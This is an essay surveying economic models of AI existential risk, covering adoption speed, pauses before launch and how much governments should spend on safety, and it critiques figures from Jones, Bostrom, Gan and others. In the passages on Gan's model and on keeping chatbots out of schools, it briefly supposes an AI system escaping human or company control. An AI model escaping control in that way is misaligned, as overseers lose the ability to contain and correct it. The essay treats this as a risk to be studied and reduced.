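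*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a similar choice for a single company, which can wait, run a pilot or deploy AI fully. Waiting is valuable only because the company can see how AI develops before deciding whether to pay a cost it cannot recover, and a pilot is valuable only because it leaves the company better prepared for that decision. The same is true for society, so a trial would have little value if a government would not or could not stop a technology after a bad result.

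### When quiet years mean less

Some side effects may become visible only after many people have used a technology for years, so neither rapid adoption nor waiting would reveal them quickly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use and learning over time in a model where society can never reduce its use of the technology. Adopting slowly then has an extra benefit, because society can still stop at a low level of use if bad news arrives later.

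Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models looks premature in hindsight. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught us a great deal. This is some evidence for learning from use. But a good outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking at the time, and harms that take years to appear would not have shown up yet.

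Delays of this kind make years without news of a disaster weaker evidence of safety. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner who may already have triggered a catastrophe that has not yet arrived. They find that the planner may stop experimenting, then resume once enough time has passed to show that the earlier steps were probably safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration, if news of a disaster took ten years to come out, the believed probability of a disaster after 40 years without such news would be 5.3 percent instead of 3.3 percent. However, a planner who discounts the future gives less weight to a delayed harm, which makes experimenting more attractive.

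Years of light use without a disaster are also weak evidence that heavy use is safe, because the risk may rise with use. In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), the chance of a catastrophe rises once the total of past actions crosses an unknown tipping point.

### Disasters people survive and disasters they don't

The initial chance of a disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration is 20 percent times 5 percent, or 1 percent a year, the same as the annual extinction risk in Jones's main example. If every sector used the new technology and a disaster struck while the old and new technologies were still about equally good, society would lose about 1.5 times its annual output each year. Extinction in Jones's calibration is about four times as bad, equivalent to losing six times annual consumption each year. In a stuck sector with damages of five times output, the loss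 is nearly as large as Jones's, relative to the size of the sector.

The more important difference is that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster harms only the sectors that use the technology, so the planner can avoid most of the potential damage by keeping it out of the most dangerous ones. If a disaster would instead kill everyone even when only one sector used the technology, restricting it to 3 percent of sectors would bring all of the danger and only a small part of the benefit. The planner should then use it everywhere or nowhere, so there would be no case for spreading it gradually.

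Learning is also harder when the disaster is extinction. Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving more safely afterwards. The paper's algorithm experiments only in situations familiar enough to rule out a catastrophic error, and otherwise does nothing. A planner could apply this rule to AI, but the systems that might cause extinction are likely to be the most capable and least familiar, and the algorithm would never experiment with those.

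If the planner can learn about the risk only by using AI and surviving, it learns nothing by waiting. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI carries a 5 percent annual risk of extinction, and an 80 percent chance that it carries none. With 10 percent growth and γ = 2, Jones's planner would therefore start using the AI immediately and stop after about seven years, with a total extinction risk of 6 percent.

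AI could cause a disaster through its use in a particular sector, or before any sector has adopted it. Keeping chatbots out of schools until their effects are clearer would protect students from harm caused by using them there, but it would not reduce the risk of a system escaping from the company that built it.

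## Does slowing down lower the total risk?

In Jones's simple model, AI is the only threat to humanity, so the planner can always eliminate the danger by switching the AI off and giving up growth. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that stopping is safe only if existing technology is safe. A society that halted all progress today would still have nuclear weapons and know how to engineer pathogens. Each year in that condition carries some risk, so prolonging it by slowing down might make an eventual catastrophe more likely.

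Aschenbrenner suggested in a 2020 draft that humanity is living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model in a December 2024 draft, which is the source of most of the mathematics below. The latest version, from December 2025, concludes that the speed of progress that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high.

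### State risk and transition risk

State risk accrues for every year spent at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from each advance to a new level. A standing nuclear arsenal is a state risk, and switching on an AI whose behavior nobody can predict is a transition risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in a forum's wiki, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which calls transition risk "step risk".

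If all the danger is state risk, going faster is safer. Suppose the world has to cross a dangerous stretch of technology that takes 100 years at today's speed, with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. The total risk is 18 percent. At twice the speed, the crossing takes 50 years and the risk falls to under 10 percent. A society that stopped halfway would face 0.2 percent a year forever. It would have a 14 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about going backwards. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but returning to it would mean living through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

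Faster progress can lower the total risk only if it eventually leads to safety. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress might only make it happen sooner.

### The safest speed

A simple formula combines the two kinds of risk. Let s be the speed of progress, with today's speed set at 1, and let a unit of progress be what the world now achieves in a year. State risk is h per year. Transition risk is k·s^ζ per year, where ζ (zeta) measures how sharply it rises with speed. A unit of progress takes 1/s years, so the risk per unit is

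(h + k·s^ζ)/s = h/s + k·s^(ζ−1).

The table uses illustrative values of 0.2 percent for h and 0.05 percent for k.

| Speed | State risk only | Both, ζ = 1 | Both, ζ = 2 | Both, ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40% | 0.45% | 0.425% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.85% |

When ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last one. Transition risk then adds 0.05 percent at every speed, but going faster still lowers total risk because it shortens exposure to state risk. Without state risk, speed would not affect total risk. Jones's models work this way, so his planner faces the same total risk with an AI that is twice as productive and twice as dangerous.

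When ζ is above 1, crowding advances together makes each of them more dangerous, perhaps because people have less time to notice what went wrong with the last one. There is then a best finite speed, where

s^ζ = h / [(ζ−1)·k].

With ζ = 2, this gives s² = 0.2/0.05 = 4, so total risk is lowest at a speed of 2. Over 100 units of progress, the total risk is 18 percent at that speed, compared with 22 percent at today's speed and 35 percent at half today's speed.

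The 2024 draft uses a single hazard proportional to s^ζ instead of adding the two risks together. Without any safety policy, the risk per unit of progress is therefore proportional to s^(ζ−1). Faster progress is always safer if ζ is below 1 and always more dangerous if ζ is above 1, so no intermediate speed is safest. The December 2025 version combines the two risks. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but that it stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

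Slowing down from today's speed lowers the total risk whenever (ζ−1)·k is larger than h, so 2PM's inference that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions" does not follow. Suppose existing technology carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year (h), a figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from the economist Nicholas Stern, and AI progress at today's speed carries 1 percent a year (k), as in Jones's main example. With ζ = 2, the safest speed is above zero, as 2PM says, but only about a third of today's, and slowing to it cuts the risk per unit of progress from 1.1 to 0.63 percent. People who think AI is far more dangerous than existing technology therefore have a reason to want it slower, unless they also think that ζ is close to 1.

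### Why risk might rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect that the world will eventually become safe as it grows richer. Richer people value life more highly relative to consumption, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The paper proposes an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which risk rises and then falls as the economy grows. The idea resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, a pattern in which pollution rises as countries industrialize and falls once they are rich enough to clean up. Pollution has sometimes followed this pattern.

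In the model, technology A sets the most that people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a fraction x of it. The rest goes on safety, either as spending or as output lost by banning risky production. The hazard is proportional to

A^α · x^β,

with α above 0 and β above both α and 1. Better technology is more dangerous for any given x, so nothing about technology itself makes the future safe. But β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and put all further gains into safety would see the hazard fall.

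At first the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to cut x. What happens after that depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.
- If γ is 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. That is too slow, and a catastrophe is certain eventually.
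- If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, and a catastrophe is again certain.

Costa and Kahn's work implies estimates of γ between 1.3 and 1.5, which are on the optimistic side of this threshold, but Viscusi and Aldy's results would put γ below 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case with γ = 1.5, growth of 2 percent, α = 1 and β = 2. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years, and in the long run falls by 0.4 percent a year. Potential consumption grows by 2 percent a year, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8 percent because a rising share goes to safety. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent.

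Leaping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. It would also raise the risk over the next ten years from 1.1 to 1.3 percent, because the world would reach the riskier levels of technology sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in their January 2025 slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down even when concern for the long term is not.

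Very slow growth is dangerous in this model even if it never stops. With the simulation's values, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. The planner makes no sacrifices for safety before the hazard peaks. This is unrealistic, since governments already restrict pathogens and nuclear materials. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a small change to the hazard function would fix this without changing the model's long-run behavior.

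The planner's response also makes fast transitions look safer. Once the planner has begun to cut x, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1),

which is 5 in the simulation. Without a response the limit was 1. But the draft warns that this result relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works that way. Protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own.

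### Technology, consumption and bad policy

The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the 2020 draft in *High risk, low reward*. According to a forum *Summary* of that paper, he thinks the draft is the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that its model makes consumption the source of existential risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Richer people might consume less in exchange for safety, but that would do little good if the danger came from what people know how to build.

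*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a forum post about the same draft, offers a partial defense. Ideas in academic papers do no direct damage, so a civilization could know how to build nuclear weapons or advanced AI and stay safe by never building them. This argument is more convincing for nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large factories, than for a dangerous AI model that anyone can copy.

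Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives the criticism because technology now raises the hazard directly. The model does meet the objection as stated, but the dispute then becomes whether β is larger than α. If restricting the use of technology lowers risk by less than progress raises it (β < α), consumption would have to fall towards zero to prevent a catastrophe, and the speed of growth would make no difference to whether one happens. The model assumes that β is larger, without evidence that this holds for AI in particular.

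It also assumes that somebody chooses x well. The 2024 draft gives an example in which nobody does. The hazard is A·x, and x falls over time as 1/(1+t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows like the square root of time, humanity may survive. If it grows like time to the power 1.5, a catastrophe is certain, because x falls too slowly to offset the growth. Laws, treaties and research on controlling AI all take calendar time, so this example may fit AI better than the optimal planner does.

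Rivalry is another reason to doubt that wealth brings safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the first draft, a commenter points out that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result. They also say the result applies only when all technology speeds up together. Slowing AI while speeding up vaccines could be safer than changing the pace of all technology, and most proposals to slow down are about AI alone.

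### Pausing to make AI safer

So far, the only benefit of going slowly has been a lower transition risk. A pause could also give researchers time to make the technology safer, which is different from waiting to see whether harms appear.

Houlden extends Jones's model so that the economy keeps growing while the AI is off, then adds the assumption that the AI's extinction risk falls during a pause. Using the AI brings 30 percent growth and an extinction risk that starts at 1 percent a year. If that risk falls by 10 percent for each year of the pause, a 5-year pause lowers it to 0.6 percent a year and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent.

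The original post found that pausing was worthwhile only if γ was low or the planner discounted the future very little. In August 2025 Houlden added a notice that the code behind the table of best pauses contained an error. The code had stopped at local optima, meaning pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is best for some planners who, according to the old table, should start at once.

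In the model with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, a planner who doesn't pause runs the AI for 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of 2.4 percent. If the annual risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner does best to wait about 14 years and then run the AI for about 6, at a total risk of 1.5 percent. Waiting makes the AI worth about 80 percent more to the planner. The planner loses little by waiting because ordinary growth continues in the meantime and discounting shrinks only the gain from AI, which is already modest when γ is 2.

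Houlden also reports that a six-month pause would lower welfare in most cases, even if it cut the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. This seems inconsistent with the model as the post describes it. With the same γ and discount rate, either reduction would raise welfare by more than the half-year delay would lower it.

This model shares the assumption, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject, that nobody is in danger while the planner waits. That assumption makes long pauses look better than they would in a world with other risks.

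### When another month of waiting pays

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, puts a price on waiting. The planner will launch a superintelligent AI at some date and wants humanity to survive. Let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r the rate at which safety work reduces P, and m the annual chance that something else kills everyone first. Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at rate r·P. It costs m·(1−P), since a catastrophe before the launch only matters if the launch would have succeeded. The planner should wait until the two are equal, which happens when

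P = m/(m + r).

If the risk P falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the planner launches when P is about 1 percent. Reaching that level from 20 percent takes 29 years. If P falls by only 3 percent a year, the planner accepts a risk of about 3 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

People who care only about their own survival should accept much more risk, because ordinary death threatens them too. With m at 2.5 percent a year, the same formula gives a launch risk of 19 percent. Binder worries that spreading safety techniques could therefore backfire, presumably because the techniques might lower the risk enough for such people to accept a launch while the danger to humanity was still far too high.

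Bostrom applies similar reasoning to everyone alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly five million a month, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. The annual death rates in his model are 2.5 percent without superintelligence (m₀) and 0.07 percent with it (m₁). Expected years of life are highest if the launch happens when

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the launch risk, P, is 50 percent and safety work lowers it by a tenth of its current value each year. Waiting a month then cuts the risk by 0.44 percentage points. About 0.2 percent of people die during that month, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds deaths equal to about 0.1 percent of the population and is clearly worthwhile. When P reaches 19 percent, another month of waiting cuts the risk by only 0.16 points, which is about equal to the share of people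 who die because of the delay.

The table gives Bostrom's best delays for several starting risks. The last column follows from the formula.

| Fall in risk per year | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
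| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when safety progress is slow but not negligible. If progress is fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, and if there is hardly any progress, waiting achieves little.

Discounting lengthens the delay, because the centuries of extra life lie mostly in the distant future. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of only 1 percent a year, the same rate lengthens it from nothing to 29 years. If superintelligence also made life twice as good, people would want it sooner. At the same discount rate, with a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the delay would shrink from 11 years to under 7.

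### Replies to Bostrom

The constant death rate of 2.5 percent makes short delays look more harmful than they are. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to only about 0.8 percent of the world's eight billion people each year. Most of the others will die decades from now, in old age. With today's actual death rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 6 percent, rather than 19 percent. For a longer wait, the right death rate is somewhat higher, because the people now alive will be older. Even so, if the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is several years rather than eight months.

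Other objections are about values. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter notes that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom agrees, and says that concern for children favors a later launch while concern for parents favors an earlier one.

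Counting expected years of life also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second bargain, which suggests that this measure is a poor guide for a planner even if only existing people matter.

Binder's calculation is more accurate for a planner who also counts future generations, and it implies that the planner should wait until the risk is much lower.

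### Pausing early or late

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Until the AI in question exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they can test the real system directly, followed by diminishing returns.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready. It falls at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months, then 50 percent a year for one year, then 10 percent a year. The planner waits through the two fast stages, which bring the risk down to about 6 percent, and launches after 15 months because further progress is too slow to justify the delay. If the risk had started at 80 percent, the wait would be about three years.

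In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth speeding up AI development to start this productive period sooner, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A planner who follows it needs to be sure they can stop before launch. If competitors or impatient owners would force an immediate launch, hurrying gives up the slower safety progress made during development without gaining the productive period.

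He also models safety tests, in which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue the safety work if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about timing in a model of an 18-month period of rapid AI progress, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but the existing AI remains dangerous. A month of pausing is therefore worth

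m·A − w,

where m is now the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come and w is the hazard of the current system. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. The value then falls and turns negative just before month 16, when the current system is very dangerous and little of the danger still lies ahead.

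Gan finds that a year-long pause should come at the start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. The best date moves to month 9 only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful for later systems. Even then, waiting until month 9 only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 27 percent.

The two models differ mainly in what happens during a late pause. In Bostrom's model, the finished AI has not yet been deployed and does not add to the danger during the pause, at least in his main cases. In Gan's, the AI is already in use and may escape human control at any time. A late pause is therefore attractive if a company can keep a powerful system contained while studying it. Otherwise, an early pause is better.

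Whether a pause lowers the total risk also depends on how the time is used. In Gan's model, a pause that moves computing power from building stronger AI to safety research can lower the total risk until month 16.7. If all the computing power serves customers instead, pausing stops helping at month 14.8. If nobody learned anything, pausing would add to the risk from the first day.

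## How much should be spent on reducing the risk?

Society can also pay for safety work while AI development continues. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, argues that under most assumptions the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on this work, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford article about the paper, puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

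In Jones's earlier models, the planner could refuse AI. In this one, somebody will build it regardless, and the planner decides only how much consumption to give up to make it less dangerous. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years.

### The spending rule

Each person has an income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. If V is the discounted utility of the life that remains after the danger has passed, the planner maximizes

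u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·V.

Another dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) in lost consumption. It lowers the risk by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x)·V. The planner spends until the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·V.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)·c gives Jones's rule. With s for the share of income that goes to safety,

s/(1−s) = ε · δ · W.

Here ε, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. δ is the risk that remains, and W is the value of remaining life, V/(u′(c)·c), in years of consumption.

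For a quick estimate, Jones chooses numbers meant to be low. If 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of itself, ε is 0.01. The risk is 1 percent, and the value of a statistical life makes W about 180 years of consumption. Then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so safety should get about 1.8 percent of GDP.

### The full model

The full model replaces the guess about ε with an assumption about what money can achieve. At the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If society spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

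δ = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10s).

The best share then satisfies

2^(10s) = 6.93 × 0.5% × 122 × (1−s)².

The 6.93 is 10 times the natural logarithm of 2 and reflects how quickly spending reduces the removable risk. The 122 is the 180 years of consumption, cut by a quarter because a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, then discounted at 1 percent a year for those 10 years. The last term appears because γ is 2, which means people value the next dollar more after giving up some consumption.

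At s = 15.8 percent, the left side (2^1.58) and the right side (4.23 × 0.842²) both equal 3.0. Jones therefore concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the answer.

| Assumption changed | Share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
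| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a statistical life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
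| Modest weight on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row adds one future generation, as large as the present population, and triples the value at stake.

Only the risk that spending could remove affects how much should be spent. A 10 percent risk of which money could remove a twentieth justifies the same spending as a 1 percent risk of which it could remove half. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone, and that nothing can be done, should therefore spend nothing on safety. The best share of GDP to spend rises as the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate goes from a fifth to a half, then falls as it goes to four fifths, because a small amount of very effective spending already removes most of that risk.

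Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. These varied the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million, along with the effectiveness of spending and the length of the period. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best amount was zero in only 13 percent of the runs.

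### When the right amount is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar isn't worth it. Jones's approximate test for this multiplies three numbers: the part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the planner spends nothing. At the baseline it is

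0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

A fivefold fall in either the effectiveness of spending or the removable part would lower it to 0.6, and an initial risk of 0.1 percent would lower it to 0.3. The zeros in the simulations come from cases like these, where the danger is small, spending does little to reduce the danger, or both.

But the 10 does not belong in this test. Spending for ten years buys ten times as much safety, but people also give up consumption in each of those years. Jones's March 2025 draft counts the safety from all ten years but the lost consumption from only one, and Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the test unchanged. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of a risk that people would pay 0.6 years' GDP to eliminate, so each dollar buys about 30 cents' worth of safety.

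In the baseline result, someone who gives up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years loses the equivalent of 1.58 years of consumption. This lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. Because remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption, this reduction is worth only 0.41 years, about a quarter of the consumption given up.

Counting the full cost divides the right side of the condition by 10. At the baseline, the right side is 0.42 before any spending, so the best share is zero. The best share is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 2.7 percent. Over the ranges Jones simulated, some spending is worthwhile in about 15 percent of cases instead of 67 percent. The quick estimate falls from 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year.

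For a ten-year period, Jones's spending shares are correct for risks ten times as large. A 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a 10 percent risk 15.8 percent. Under the other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but these estimates were not limited to the next ten years.

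The full model's baseline result of zero spending depends on a very pessimistic assumption about what the first few hundred billion dollars would achieve, so it is not a good reason to spend nothing. In that model, spending 1 percent of GDP for a decade lowers the risk only from 1 percent to about 0.97 percent. The quick estimate is positive because it assumes that the first dollars achieve far more than later ones, as they usually do in research.

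A simpler test doesn't require assuming any particular curve. On Jones's numbers, an American life at the end of the decade is worth about $6.8 million today, so the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion. Spending $310 billion a year for ten years costs $3.1 trillion, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.13 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.87 percent. In his slides, Jones also calls $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify", and that would need to lower the risk by about 0.04 points. Both reductions seem possible, but the value of life alone doesn't show that the spending would achieve them.

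### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this kind of test more widely, to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. They count any event that kills at least five billion people. Combining estimates by Ord, they put the risk at 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent over the next decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

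They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, in their judgment, lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has four steps:

1. In a catastrophe that kills five billion of at most nine billion people, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
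2. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation then used, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If society pays all the costs now and receives the benefit only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, which is still more than the cost.

These choices are cautious. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-point fall in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are 20 times the costs.

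Longtermists, who think what happens to people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now, often argue for preventing extinction because a vast number of people might live if humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy could not act on this argument, because it would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use every day, already supports far more spending than they now undertake.

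The weak part of the argument is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a low bar. The measures would break even if they reduced the risk by 0.06 points. The argument also gives little direct support to the amounts Jones suggests spending on AI. Most of the spending Shulman and Thornley propose is for defenses against pandemics, such as better protective equipment, vaccine research and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, while Jones suggests at least 30 times as much every year. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by even 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000.

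### What people paid to avoid Covid-19

Jones also appeals to what society has already been willing to pay to avoid a deadly risk. Covid-19 killed around 0.3 percent of the people it threatened, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. Paying at the same rate to avoid a 1 percent risk from AI would cost about 13 percent of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3 percent a year, close to the minimum that Jones recommends.

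The comparison has limits, some of which Jones acknowledges. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. It may have been too low. A model that Jones built in 2020 with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that Americans would have given up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 percent. Giving up 4 percent also did not make Americans completely safe, since 1.3 million died.

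Judith Chevalier, an economist who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, adds that much of the benefit of avoiding Covid-19 went to the people and governments that acted to avoid it. People who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. If AI safety research prevents extinction, it protects everyone, including people and countries that contributed nothing.

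### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Chevalier thinks asteroids are a closer parallel, because a large one could kill everyone and no country can keep the benefit of deflecting it to itself. NASA began serious work on deflection in 2015, and in 2022 its DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier estimates what this spending implies about the value of a life:

1. Without any defense, an asteroid fatal to the United States or much of it has a chance of about 2.4 in a million each year.
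2. If NASA's work halves the danger, the risk over ten years falls by 12 in a million.
3. Among 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives on average.
4. The work cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, so the government paid roughly $0.75 million per life.

Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million before discounting. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

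The estimate is rough. About two fifths of the danger in the first step comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and the calculation treats a strike on the United States by one of these as killing everyone in the country. Without the smaller asteroids, the figure is about $1.2 million per life, still only a sixth of Jones's. However, NASA's work should protect people for much longer than ten years, and counting those later years would lower the figure.

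Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the same number of separate deaths, in which case Jones's estimates are too high. Or they may value their lives as much as Jones assumes, but put little pressure on politicians because very small probabilities are hard to understand. The second explanation is more convincing. Jones's baseline only adds up what each person would pay to avoid dying, and gives no weight to future generations or to the survival of humanity as such. It would be odd for people to pay a tenth as much because everyone else would die too. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of Americans called asteroid defense a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA should not do it at all. But respondents did not have to pay for the defense they supported, and they might object if they did.

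Free-riding, in which each country leaves the work to others, is another possible cause. It explains why most countries spend nothing, but it explains only part of the American shortfall, since Chevalier counts only American lives and still finds that the United States spends too little to protect them. Cooperation would matter more for expensive projects. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious numbers, a $1 trillion program that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

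Chevalier expects these problems to be worse for AI. Voters can check an astronomer's estimate of an asteroid's path more easily than anyone's guess about AI. A country that holds back its own AI industry also gives up profits, which others may try to take.

### What society spends now

Spending on AI safety is far below Jones's figures, but it is growing fast. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* article, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. That was 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified.

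A newer list of grantmakers, the *ai safety funder bulletin*, gives much larger sums. Its figures add up to about $540 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with a little double counting. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for about $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and the totals leave out governments and AI companies.

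The companies may now spend as much on reducing the risk as the philanthropists do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of that month. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

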